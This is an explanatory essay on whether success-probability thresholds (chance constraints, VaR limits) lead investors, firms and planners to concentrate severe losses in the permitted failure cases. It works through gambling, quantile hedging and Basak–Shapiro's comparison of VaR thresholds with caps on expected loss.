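# Whether requiring success with a minimum probability leads agents to gamble with the rest

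## What does a probability threshold require, and what does it leave open?

A probability threshold requires a plan to reach its goal with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. Optimisation researchers call any such requirement a chance constraint. Banks cap the chance that a trading loss will exceed a certain size, utilities aim to meet demand in all but a few hours of the year, and some automated planners let the user set how likely success must be. Thresholds are useful because guaranteeing success is usually too expensive or impossible, and a percentage is easy to write into a rule.

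A 95% threshold allows failure in the other 5% of cases, however severe. A heating network that misses its target may leave a few flats chilly for an evening, or it may burst the pipes of a whole district. The agent (the person, firm or computer program that picks the plan) often has some influence over which kind of failure the 5% contains. A rule can permit the agent to put large gambles or even catastrophes in that 5% without giving it a reason to do so.

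The idea goes back to the 1950s, in two versions. In 1952, A. D. Roy proposed that investors pick the portfolio least likely to end in disaster, which economists call the safety-first rule. Chance constraints came from work on scheduling heating oil production, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds described in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). Charnes and Cooper set out the general method a year later in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) recounts how the problem arose at Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company's policy was to supply all demand, but extreme weather could push demand beyond its resources, as had happened several times. An earlier model had treated the weather as an opponent in a game, with a "clairvoyant malevolence" that weather does not have. The new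 model restated the policy as a rule that had to hold almost all the time. Extraordinary measures outside the company's control had relieved the past crises, so the constraint could ignore the worst cases partly because others dealt with them.

### Stating the requirement exactly

A few terms are enough:

- The outcome O is everything that results from a plan, side effects included. It depends on the plan and on chance: O = f(plan, chance).
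- The goal G is the set of outcomes that count as success. The agent succeeds when O ∈ G, that is, when the outcome belongs to that set.
- The success threshold p is the minimum probability with which the agent must reach its goal: P(O ∈ G) ≥ p.
- The failure allowance is the probability of failure that the threshold tolerates, 1 − p. With p = 0.95 it is 0.05.
- The tail is the worst outcomes the plan can produce, with their probabilities. If D is the damage done, the values of P(D > z) for large z describe it.
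- A policy π is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may meet: action = π(situation).

Policies matter because most agents make repeated choices and respond to what happens in between. An oil company sets this month's production after seeing last month's weather, so its policy is a rule for responding to weather. A threshold can apply to a whole policy. For an agent that moves between states, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the standard form as the probability, under a given policy, of entering a set of target states within k steps. The threshold requires this probability to be at least p.

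A plan's worst outcomes, its tail, can include successes, because a plan may reach its goal and do great damage on the way. In the simpler cases below, damage comes only with failure.

### Why the size of a failure drops out

If every failure scores 1 and every success scores 0, the average score is the probability of failure. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the constraint this way, with an indicator that switches from 0 to 1 when the accumulated cost of a run exceeds its limit. A run that exceeds the limit scores 1 no matter how large the excess is.

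The general argument is short. Take a plan that meets the threshold and replace each of its failures with a worse failure, leaving the successes alone. Call the new outcome h(O). Since h never turns a failure into a success or the reverse, h(O) belongs to G exactly when O does, and therefore

P(h(O) ∈ G) = P(O ∈ G).

The altered plan meets the threshold by the same margin as the original, however bad the new failures are, because only their total probability counts. In *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) use a similar idea to test measures of financial risk. If a position has some chance of a loss, a measure sensitive to large losses must reject it once it is multiplied by a large enough number. A cap on the probability of loss fails this test because multiplying a position doesn't change its chance of losing money.

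The argument has two limits. First, if p = 1, failure has probability zero, so there is nothing to make worse. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) places this case at one end of a scale, where an investor who must stay above a floor with certainty is a "portfolio insurer". At the other end, an investor who may fall below the floor with probability 1 has no constraint. Second, the argument assumes that making failures worse doesn't change the chance of success, which is sometimes false. A firm that goes bankrupt in March will miss its April targets, so if the goal includes those targets, a risk of bankruptcy in March lowers the probability of success.

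A threshold leaves open which situations end in failure, as well as how severe the failures are. Charnes and Cooper's group divided the possible events into an "acceptance region", where a given policy satisfies the condition, and a "rejection region", where it does not. The threshold limits the total probability of the rejection region, and the optimisation determines which events fall in it. Charnes and colleagues considered this a strength because the planner need not list the exceptional situations in advance. But the person who sets the threshold may learn only afterwards which situations the agent has given up on.

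Even the size of the failure allowance depends on whether the threshold applies to each condition separately or to all of them together. The same 1972 survey distinguishes these as individual and joint chance constraints. Suppose a plan must satisfy each of five conditions with 95% probability. The chance that at least one condition fails can then reach about 23% if failures are independent, or 25% if they never coincide. A joint constraint at 95% would limit that chance to 5%.

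A probability threshold leaves the severity of failure open but strictly limits its frequency. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, studied an investor who maximises expected wealth while keeping the probability of ruin under a fixed cap. This investor would refuse even a small increase above the cap, however much expected wealth it added. Arzac points out that this conflicts with two axioms of expected utility theory, continuity and independence, and that no utility function can reproduce the investor's ranking. An agent who simply thought ruin very bad would accept a slightly higher probability of it for a large enough reward, and would care how severe it was.

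A probability threshold can be reasonable when all failures are equally bad, or nearly so. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) looks for the portfolio most likely to carry a saver through a fixed schedule of investments and withdrawals. The saver either completes the schedule or doesn't, so for that purpose only the probability of completing it matters. A threshold can also be reasonable when severity matters but nobody can estimate it. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev note in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (2008) that ignoring the extreme tail can be an advantage when the models of it are poor, because a bad estimate of rare losses can mislead more than no estimate. In their opposite example, a trader sells "naked" options (promises to pay out on a market move, with nothing held in reserve against it). The trader has a very small chance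 of an extremely large loss, which a limit on the probability of loss may miss entirely.

### Three plans, three uses of probability

Suppose an agent must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.95 and has three plans to choose from. The agent gets a plan's savings whether or not the plan succeeds, a successful plan does no damage, and savings and damage are measured in the same units.

| Plan | Probability of success | Damage if it fails | Savings | Expected damage | Savings minus expected damage |
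|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.95 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.95 | 1,000 | 4 | 50 | −46 |

All three meet the threshold. Which one the agent takes depends on the job that probability does in its decision.

An agent that maximises the probability of success, like Roy's investor, picks A, since 0.99 is higher than 0.95. It ignores both the savings and the damage, so it would be indifferent between B and C if A were unavailable. In *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Kirby (1965) noticed the same indifference among successful outcomes. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching a level k gains nothing by exceeding k, so such a problem usually has many optimal solutions with quite different results.

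Other agents maximise something else and treat the threshold as a condition to satisfy. Given the same threshold and the same plans, their choice depends on what they maximise. An agent that values savings and bears none of the damage compares 0, 3 and 4 and picks C. One that values savings minus damage compares −0.1, 2.5 and −46 and picks B.

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its threshold and does not look for the best one, so it may take A, B or C. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) describes an automated planner that works this way. It computes the probability that its current plan will achieve the goal, stops if that probability has reached the threshold, and otherwise adds steps and tries again. In the paper's example, the planner must process, paint and ship parts with a threshold of 0.8. Repainting without inspecting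 cannot raise the probability above 0.7, so the planner has to add an inspection and act on its result. Given A, B and C, such a planner would take whichever it built first, without favoring or avoiding C. If it were equally likely to build each one first, its expected damage would be about 16.9, nearly all of it from C.

The older literature does not always keep these uses apart. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, distinguish models that maximise an expected value from models that maximise a probability, and they connect the latter with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing. The connection makes sense if the agent has a fixed standard for a satisfactory result and wants the best chance of meeting it. But that agent is still maximising a probability, so it would choose A every time, which the satisficer in the example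 would not do.

### Measuring what the threshold leaves out

Two measures from finance make the difference between the plans visible. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss exceeded with only a given small probability, called the tail share. For damage D and tail share q,

VaR = the smallest z for which P(D > z) ≤ q.

At a tail share of 5%, the VaR of damage is 0 for all three plans, because each does no damage at least 95% of the time. Sarykalin and colleagues state that a limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint on losses, so this is the same probability threshold in another notation. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call it a "very serious shortcoming" that VaR does not measure how far losses may run beyond the cut-off. VaR can also jump after a small change in the tail share. Cutting the share from 5% to 4% raises the VaR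 of plan B from 0 to 10 and that of plan C from 0 to 1,000, while plan A stays at 0.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst tail share of cases. Finance also calls it expected shortfall. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for it is

CVaR = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(D − c, 0)] / q },

where E stands for the expected value. For these plans the minimum occurs at c = 0, which leaves expected damage divided by the tail share:

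- Plan A: 0.1 / 0.05 = 2
- Plan B: 0.5 / 0.05 = 10
- Plan C: 50 / 0.05 = 1,000

Plan A's CVaR is 2, even though its failures always do damage of 10, because CVaR averages the damage over the worst 5% of cases. For plan A, that 5% consists of the 1% of cases in which it fails and another 4% in which it succeeds and does no damage. Plans B and C fail in exactly 5% of cases, so their CVaR is the damage on failure.

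The two kinds of measure provide different information, and engineers sometimes want both. *Risk-Aware Unit Commitment in District Heating Networks* (2026) addresses a problem closely related to the heating-oil problem that *Cost Horizons* addressed almost seventy years earlier. It uses a chance constraint to bound how often the network leaves demand unmet and CVaR to measure how severe the shortfalls are. A limit on CVaR might not make agents behave better, since they can adapt to that limit too.

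Plan C has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 1,000, and it meets the threshold. All three plans do, so the threshold gives no one a reason to choose C over the others. Without it, the probability maximiser would still pick A, the saver who bears no damage would still pick C, and the agent that counts damage would still pick B. The saver prefers C to B because C saves one more unit and someone else bears the damage when it fails. If C saved 2.9 instead of 4, the saver would pick B, even with the threshold and the damage unchanged. If the saver bore a fraction k of the damage, C would be worth 4 − 50k and B would be worth 3 − 0.5k, so the saver would switch to B once k exceeded about 0.02.

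## What does an agent do if it cares only about reaching the goal?

An agent that maximises its probability of success picks plan A from the three fixed plans above, and plan A also has the lowest expected damage. But many agents can design their own plans. An investor, for example, can trade assets to move money from some outcomes to others. Money that would be left after a failure is worthless to an agent that counts only successes, so the agent has a reason to spend it on a better chance of success.

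### Bold play

Suppose a casino player has 50 and needs 100. Each bet pays even money and wins with probability 0.4, and the player stops on reaching 100 or 0. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in a 1965 book that no strategy is more likely to reach the goal than "bold play", which means betting everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. From 50, bold play is a single bet of 50, which succeeds with probability 0.4.

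Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, works out the chances of a player who makes equal bets instead. When the goal is double the starting money, his formula reduces to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (0.6/0.4)ⁿ),

where n is the number of lost bets in a row that would ruin the player.

| Size of each bet | Probability of reaching 100 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.017 |
| 1 | about 1 in 640 million |

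Small bets do so badly because the casino keeps, on average, 20% of every stake. The player ends with either 100 or nothing, so expected final wealth is 100 times the probability of success. It also equals the starting 50 minus the casino's expected take. Putting the two together,

P(success) = 0.5 − 0.002 × (expected total amount staked).

A single bet of 50 reaches the goal with probability 0.4. A player who bets 1 at a time stakes about 250 in total before the game ends, which lowers that probability almost to zero. Variance helps at bad odds because it ends the game before the casino has taken much.

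When the odds favor the player, the sign in the formula changes. If each bet wins with probability 0.6, the casino loses 20% of every stake on average, and the formula becomes 0.5 *plus* 0.002 times the total staked. The player should therefore make many small bets to stake as much as possible in total. Bold play succeeds with probability 0.6, while betting 1 at a time fails only about once in 640 million attempts. Dubins (1998), in *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities*, showed that always betting the minimum is optimal whenever every win probability is at least one half.

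Bold play is not always the best strategy, even at bad odds. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* identifies caps on the stake under which it may not be, and *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* cites Dubins's result that it can also be suboptimal when the odds depend on how much money the player has. Even in the basic game, it is not the only optimal strategy. Siegrist shows that a player with 40 can stake all of it or stake 10 to try to reach 50 first, and that both can give the same chance of success.

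A deadline can make large bets the best choice even at good odds. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, consider a player who wants to turn 100 into 200 and wins each bet with probability 0.6. Betting 1 at a time takes 500 rounds on average. Staking about a tenth of current wealth each time cuts this to about 45 rounds and still succeeds 99.99% of the time. For a player with a fixed number of rounds, they find the best stake by working backwards from the last round. For a player who has 50 and needs 100, their method gives staking everything as the best strategy with one or two rounds left, which succeeds with probability 0.6. With three rounds left, staking 25 first is better and raises the probability to 0.648.

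### An investor with a deadline

Investors usually expect stocks to earn more than cash, so the stock market is a favourable game, but many financial goals have deadlines. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, found the policy that maximises the probability of reaching a given level of wealth by a fixed time. Under this policy, an investor with a single stock trades to reproduce a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum, here equal to the goal, if the stock ends above a certain price and nothing otherwise.

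For example, suppose an investor has 60, needs 100, and earns no interest on cash. The economy can end up in one of three states, and for each state the investor can buy a security that pays 1 in that state and nothing in the others.

| | Boom | Normal | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Price of the security | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Price per unit of probability | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
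| Wealth if the investor holds cash | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wealth if the investor maximises P(success) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Wealth above 100 adds nothing to the probability of success, and neither does wealth that falls short of 100. The investor should therefore have either 100 or nothing in each state, and should cover the states with the lowest price per unit of probability first, until the money runs out. Money for a slump is expensive relative to the slump's probability because people particularly want money then. Covering the boom and the normal state costs 30 each, which uses up the investor's 60, so the investor succeeds with probability 0.8 and has nothing in a slump. Holding cash would leave 60 in every state and never reach the goal.

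This rule is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to design tests. A test has a limit on its probability of a false alarm, and the best test signals an effect for the observations that add the most power to detect a real one per unit of false-alarm probability. In the investor's problem, the budget corresponds to the false-alarm limit and the probability of success corresponds to power. Föllmer and Leukert (1999) solve a general version of the problem this way in *Quantile hedging*.

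The same argument yields Browne's formula when the stock price moves continuously and its log return has a normal distribution. Suppose the investor has x, needs g after T years, and earns interest at rate r on cash. The price of each state can be treated as a probability multiplied by a discount for interest. These "pricing probabilities" describe a stock that earns only r on average, although the investor expects it to earn more. High stock prices are therefore cheap relative to how likely they are, and the investor should buy every state in which the stock ends above some cut-off. The money runs out when the pricing probability of those states reaches x·e^{rT}/g, the fraction of the goal that cash alone would reach. This puts the cut-off Φ⁻¹(x·e^{rT}/g) standard deviations below the average log return under the pricing probabilities. The true average is higher by κ√T standard deviations,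 so

maximum P(success) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(x·e^{rT}/g) + κ√T).

- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
- e^{rT} is the factor by which cash grows before the deadline.
- κ is the stock's expected annual return above r, divided by its volatility (the standard deviation of its annual returns).

Suppose the investor starts with 90% of the goal, with r = 0, κ = 0.4 and T = 1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, adding 0.4 gives 1.68, and Φ(1.68) is about 0.954. The investor therefore reaches the goal with probability of about 0.954, which meets a 95% threshold, and otherwise loses everything.

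When the stock has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, this investor fails only if it falls by more than about 24%. If the investor instead put all 90 into the stock and held it, they would reach 100 only 41% of the time but would have at least 69 left in 95% of cases. The optimal policy raises the chance of success to 95% by giving up any gains above 100 and leaving the investor with nothing if it fails.

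An investor with 90 can hardly meet a 95% threshold without risking almost everything, because a plan that succeeds exactly 95% of the time can guarantee at most about 6 after a failure. An investor with 98 could meet the same threshold and still guarantee about 81, so the threshold permits this investor to risk losing everything but doesn't require it. But if this investor maximises the probability of success, it will give up the guaranteed 81 to raise that probability from 0.95 to 0.993.

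The policy doesn't look like a gamble at the start, when the investor with 90 holds about 88 in stock. But if wealth has dropped to 50 with a week to go, it requires about 1,400 in stock, nearly all bought with borrowed money. Krabichler and Wunsch (2021), in *Hedging Goals*, criticise the policy for this growing leverage. In their example, an investor who starts with two-thirds of the goal has about a 25% chance of losing everything.

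### Quantile hedging

The goal can also be a debt whose size depends on the market. Suppose a bank has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share ends above that price, the bank owes the difference. With enough capital, the bank can trade so that it always has exactly what it owes. For a bank with less, Föllmer and Leukert propose quantile hedging, in which the bank covers the debt in a set of cases chosen to have the highest possible total probability and holds nothing in the rest. The reverse problem is to find the least capital that covers the debt with a given probability.

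In the numerical example, the option runs for ten years on a share with extremely high volatility (100% a year). Accepting a 1% chance of failure cuts the capital required by 25%, a 5% chance cuts it by 51%, and a 10% chance cuts it by 67%.

The savings are this large because the bank gives up the cases that are most expensive to cover, which here are those in which it owes the most. With a 1% failure allowance, the bank fails only if the share ends at more than about 1,500 times its starting price. It then owes that amount and has nothing to pay with. (If the share's expected growth is high enough relative to its volatility, the bank gives up a middle band of prices instead, because very high prices are then likely enough to be worth covering.) When severe cases take a lot of resources to prevent, an agent that maximises its chance of success tends to use its failure allowance on them. Föllmer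 and Leukert acknowledge that their method can be criticised for ignoring the size of the shortfall.

### Penalising the size of the miss

An obvious remedy is to have the agent minimise its expected deficit, the average amount by which it falls short of the goal, counting success as zero. A total loss then counts for more than a near miss. But Krabichler and Wunsch prove that for a fixed goal this gives exactly the same policy as maximising the probability of success. (They call the measure expected shortfall, but it is not CVaR.)

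In the three-state example, each unit of money spent on the boom reduces the expected deficit by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, while a unit spent on the normal state reduces it by 1 and a unit spent on the slump by 0.5. These rates stay the same whatever the remaining deficit, so the investor first raises the boom payoff to 100, then the normal payoff, and again has nothing left for the slump. A linear penalty counts a loss of 100 as ten times worse than a loss of 10, but an unlikely total loss can still look better than a certain small one. For the investor with 90, holding cash has an expected deficit of 10, while the all-or-nothing bet has an expected deficit of 4.6.

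The equivalence depends on the goal being a fixed amount. *Efficient Hedging*, by Föllmer and Leukert, gives an example with the seller of a call option, whose debt rises with the share price. A seller who maximises the probability of success stops covering the debt above some share price, whereas one who minimises the expected deficit covers it only above some share price. Covering a large debt takes a lot of money and adds only one more success, but each unit covered reduces the expected deficit.

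A convex penalty, which grows faster than the deficit, removes the all-or-nothing bet. If the three-state investor minimises the expected *square* of the deficit, the first units of money put into an empty state reduce the expected penalty more than the last units that bring another state up to 100, so the investor spreads the money out. The best plan leaves 81 in a boom, 69 in normal times and 37.5 in a slump.

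That plan never reaches 100. Föllmer and Leukert show that this holds generally for smooth convex penalties that start off flat, because the last small part of the deficit carries almost no penalty and is never worth paying to remove. Krabichler and Wunsch calculate the effect for an investor who starts with 70 and wants 100 in ten years. Cash earns 1% a year, and the stock has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 30%.

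| Penalty | P(success) | Average final wealth | Wealth at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 0.93 | 93 | 0 |
| Deficit to the power 1.5 | 0 | 89 | 50 |
| Deficit to the power 5 | 0 | 80 | 74 |

As the power rises, the investor moves towards holding only cash, which would grow to 77. An agent with one of these convex penalties would fail any success threshold unless the threshold were imposed as a separate condition or the penalty were measured from a level somewhat above the real goal. Other hedging methods cap the size of the shortfall directly.

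### What the models assume

These results assume a complete market, in which the investor can buy a payoff in any one state separately. Föllmer and Leukert extend quantile hedging to incomplete markets, but the solutions are harder to find. Outside finance, agents usually have cruder ways to move resources between outcomes. A heating company can cut maintenance to buy more fuel, which may help it meet demand on ordinary cold days but may also make a breakdown in an extreme frost worse. It can't choose exactly how much damage occurs in each kind of winter. The more freely an agent can move resources between outcomes, the closer it can get to the all-or-nothing plan.

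Even with free trade, the agent sometimes gains nothing from a large bet. Krabichler and Wunsch describe an investor whose cash would fall just short of the goal and who can buy shares in a start-up that will do either very well or very badly. If the shortfall is about 1%, investing 0.6% of wealth in the start-up is enough to reach the goal if it does well. Every larger stake, up to the investor's entire wealth, gives the same probability of success, so an investor who cares only about reaching the goal has no preference among these stakes.

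The theory also assumes continuous trading without costs. When Krabichler and Wunsch simulated the 70-to-100 investor with weekly trades, the success rate fell from 93% to 47%, and trading costs of 0.5% reduced it to 1%. Average final wealth with those costs was still 88, so the policy usually ended close to the goal but below it. At the 5th percentile, the investor finished about 3 in debt. Krabichler and Wunsch also trained a neural network to minimise the expected deficit under weekly trading. Without trading costs, the network succeeded 41% of the time but kept about 49 at the 5th percentile, where the theoretical policy keeps nothing. Part of this caution may come from the training, since they smoothed the penalty for a deficit and added a small penalty for exceeding the goal. Still, an agent trained on an objective that favours an all-or-nothing bet may not learn to make one.

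The assumption that matters most for the tail is that wealth cannot fall below zero. Bouchard (2010), in *Portfolio management under risk contraints*, includes a minimum level of wealth in the quantile hedging problem to avoid "degenerate results". Without a minimum, an investor can promise to pay out huge sums in the failure cases and use the proceeds to buy success in the others. The investor with 90 could reach 100 with probability 0.99 by owing about 270 in the remaining 1% of cases. To succeed with probability 0.999, the investor would owe about 2,700 in the remaining 0.1%. There is no best plan, because a larger debt in a rarer case always buys a slightly higher chance of success. A stricter success threshold doesn't prevent this, and it increases this investor's worst-case loss.

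## What changes when the agent maximises something else and must also meet the threshold?

An agent that must meet a threshold usually has other aims too. A pension fund, for example, may want the highest return it can get while keeping at least a 95% chance of covering its pensions. This fund still values the money left after a failure, so it has less reason to bet everything on success. But the threshold can change how much the fund has left when it fails.

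### A bonus for success

Let X be the agent's final wealth, g its goal and u(X) its utility, which measures how much it values each level of wealth. A risk-averse agent gains less utility from each further unit of wealth, so it prefers a certain 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100. Under a threshold, it has to

maximise E[u(X)] subject to P(X ≥ g) ≥ p.

Adding a bonus λ for reaching the goal turns this into a problem without a constraint:

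maximise E[u(X) + λ·1{X ≥ g}],

where 1{X ≥ g} equals 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Suppose that plan X* is the best one for an agent with this bonus, and that it succeeds with probability exactly p. Any other affordable plan X does no better once the bonus counts, so

E[u(X)] + λ·P(X ≥ g) ≤ E[u(X*)] + λp.

If X also meets the threshold, P(X ≥ g) is at least p, so E[u(X)] cannot be higher than E[u(X*)]. X* is therefore also the best plan when the threshold must be met.

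The size of the bonus depends on how strict the threshold is. *S-shaped Utility Maximization with VaR Constraint and Partial Information* (2025) covers two cases. If the agent's preferred plan already meets the threshold, λ is zero and the plan doesn't change. If the constraint is binding, λ is positive and the agent succeeds with probability exactly p.

A positive λ makes utility jump at the goal, so even a cautious agent seeks risk just below it. Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and it gets a bonus of 0.44 for reaching a goal of 90. The bonus is worth as much to it as a 55% rise in wealth. The agent has 85 and can make a bet that leaves it with either 90 or 80. It would need at least a 51.5% chance of winning to take the bet without the bonus, but an 11% chance is enough with it.

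*Preference-fitting Framework* (2026) also describes a VaR limit as a change to the investor's utility function, but warns that a suitable λ may not exist. Suppose three plans succeed with probability 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 and give expected utilities of 10, 5 and 4. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent picks the plan with a utility of 5. No bonus λ for success would lead to the same choice, because it would have to be at least 100 to make that plan as good as the riskiest one and at most 25 to keep it as good as the safest one. This problem disappears if the agent can choose between plans at random. Taking the riskiest plan with probability 4/9 and the safest otherwise succeeds 95% of the time and gives an expected utility of about 6.7. Investors can usually do something similar, because they can divide up market outcomes very finely.

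The bonus also changes with the agent's wealth, the threshold and the plans on offer. Because it isn't a fixed preference, it is consistent with Arzac's result that no single utility function reproduces the choices of an agent with a fixed cap on ruin.

### Which states the agent gives up

Basak and Shapiro solved this problem for an investor who trades continuously in a complete market. The investor is risk-averse, cares about wealth at a fixed date, and must keep that wealth at or above a floor with at least a given probability. The floor corresponds to the goal g.

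Their solution relies on the state price ξ, which is the price of wealth in a state per unit of that state's probability, as in the three-state example. For each state, the investor chooses the wealth W that maximises

u(W) + λ·1{W ≥ g} − yξW.

The last term is the cost of the wealth, converted into utility by y, the utility that an extra unit of money would bring the investor at the start. Without the bonus, the investor would buy wealth in each state until the next unit was worth no more than its cost, and so would hold less in the expensive states. The bonus divides the states into three regions:

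- In good states, where ξ is low, the investor would hold more than g anyway. The bonus makes no difference to the choice.
- In intermediate states, the investor would otherwise hold less than g. Raising wealth to g costs less than the bonus is worth, so the investor holds exactly g.
- In the worst states, where ξ is high, reaching g would cost more than the bonus is worth. The investor gives up the bonus and holds what its ordinary utility recommends, which is well below g.

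Reaching g costs more in states with a higher state price, because the investor would otherwise hold less there and each unit needed to fill the gap costs more. The investor therefore gives up the most expensive states, whose total probability is exactly the failure allowance. A richer or more cautious investor would give up the same states, since the selection depends only on their prices and the failure allowance. *Relative portfolio optimization via a value at risk based constraint* (2025) finds a similar pattern when the goal is a random benchmark. An investor with logarithmic utility who must beat the benchmark with a given probability does best to beat it where it is lowest, because success costs least there.

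In one of Basak and Shapiro's examples, an investor with logarithmic utility starts with 100 and must have at least 90 after a year with a probability of 0.99. Interest is 5%, and the reward for risk (the κ of Browne's formula) is 0.4. Their formulas give the following results for this investor and three others who differ only in their constraint. For the capped investor, the expected amount by which wealth falls short of 90 must have a present value of at most 1.

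| | No constraint | 99% threshold | Cap on expected losses | 100% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ending below 90 | 28% | 1% | 3.3% | 0 |
| Probability of ending below 40 | 0.4% | 1% | under 0.01% | 0 |
| Average wealth in the worst 1% of states | 40 | 35 | 65 | 90 |
| Wealth in good states, compared with no constraint | 100% | 89% | 88% | 87% |

The 99% threshold achieves most of what a regulator would want. The investor falls below 90 far less often, and its expected deficit (counting everything below 90) drops from about 5.1 to 0.5. But it is also more than twice as likely to end below 40. It never ends between 40 and 90, the range where the bonus makes it welcome risk.

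The investor loses more in the worst states because it has to pay to insure the intermediate ones. Its budget is unchanged, so the money must come from the other states, both good and bad. With logarithmic utility, it has about 11% less in every state it does not insure. It gains nothing from being poorer in the worst states, and it still keeps an average of 35 there, while an agent that cared only about reaching the goal would keep nothing.

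The threshold increases losses modestly. Basak and Shapiro prove that for investors with constant relative risk aversion, a standard class that includes logarithmic utility, the expected size of extreme losses is at least as high with the threshold as without it. They also calculate the present value of losses below the floor in the worst states, varying the risk aversion, the horizon and the failure allowance. The constrained investor's losses are between 101% and 110% of the unconstrained investor's, and 108% in the example above.

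The threshold has a larger effect on how the investor trades near the deadline. Suppose the investor in the example has about 64 left with five weeks to go, and the market is close to the boundary between the intermediate and the worst states. The investor's plan now requires it to end with either 90 or about 40, depending on a small movement in the market, so it raises the share of its wealth in stock to about 2.7 times the unconstrained investor's share. If the market falls further, reaching 90 becomes less likely and the investor gradually returns to the unconstrained share.

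If many investors trade like this, they affect prices. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, investors under VaR limits make stock prices more volatile when the market is down and less volatile when it is up. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, change the model's assumptions about when investors consume and when the limit applies. In most of their cases, VaR limits reduce volatility and make severe market losses less likely, but the limits can make extreme losses more likely when the failure allowance is large or when investors consume much of their wealth along the way. Berkelaar and colleagues also point out that investors who especially dislike falling below a reference point behave much like investors under a VaR limit. They protect themselves against small losses, but take large risks to recover once they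 are below the reference point.

### Capping the expected loss

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the size of losses as well as their frequency. Their alternative is the cap used in the table:

E[ξ·max(g − W, 0)] ≤ ε.

The left side is the present value of the amounts by which the investor falls short of the floor. If z is the penalty needed to enforce the cap, the investor now maximises

u(W) − yξW − zξ·max(g − W, 0)

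in each state. Below the floor, a unit of wealth still costs yξ, but it also reduces the penalty by zξ. Its effective price is therefore only (y − z)ξ, and Basak and Shapiro prove that this is no higher than the price the unconstrained investor faces. The capped investor therefore keeps at least as much wealth in the worst states as it would with no constraint. It also never puts a larger share of its wealth into stock.

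The penalty works because the investor is already risk-averse. In the three-state example, minimising the expected deficit alone led to an all-or-nothing bet. Here, the utility function u gives the investor a reason to spread its losses. Because the penalty puts a kink in utility at the floor, rather than the jump created by the threshold, there is no range of wealth in which the investor welcomes risk.

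But the capped investor in the table falls below 90 in 3.3% of cases, so it would fail to meet a 99% threshold, even though it has nearly twice as much left in the worst 1% of cases.

Compared with this investor, the one who must meet a threshold does look reckless, losing 2.1 times as much in the worst states of the example. Basak and Shapiro calculate this ratio for many combinations of assumptions. It ranges from 1.01 to about 16, and they conclude that it is between two and ten in many realistic cases. The ratio is highest for long horizons, tight caps and investors who are not very risk-averse.

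Part of the gap exists because some of the caps are much stricter than the thresholds. For an investor with logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon, the losses that remain under the threshold have a present value of 0.5%, 1.1% and 1.7% of initial wealth for failure allowances of 1%, 2.5% and 5%. Basak and Shapiro's closest caps are 0.5%, 1% and 2%. With those caps, the ratios are 1.96, 1.57 and 1.31. A threshold still leaves larger losses in the worst states than a cap that allows a similar overall loss, but in these cases they are at most twice as large.

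### Recalculating the limit during trading

Basak and Shapiro's investor faces a single limit on its wealth at the end of the period. Banks usually recalculate VaR every day or week, each time estimating how much the current portfolio could lose over the next few days if nobody changes it.

A limit of this kind restricts the portfolio directly. Suppose a bank must keep its chance of losing more than 5% of its wealth over ten trading days to at most 1%, and can hold a stock with a volatility of 20% a year. If returns are roughly normal and average zero over so short a time, the stock has a 1% chance of falling by more than about 9.3%. The bank can therefore hold at most 54% of its wealth in the stock. It can meet the limit only by holding a smaller position, which reduces every loss. Planning later trades that would push losses into a few terrible states does not help, because the calculation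 leaves out later trades.

Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, show that this removes the problem in their model. An investor whose VaR limit is under constant review always takes less risk than an unconstrained investor and is less likely to suffer extreme losses. They also find that any such VaR limit has an equivalent limit on the average loss in the tail. In the example of the bank, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is about 5.7% of its wealth, so a 5.7% limit on CVaR would lead to the same position. (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, argue that access to derivatives can defeat a constantly reviewed CVaR limit if the trader cares little about extreme losses.)

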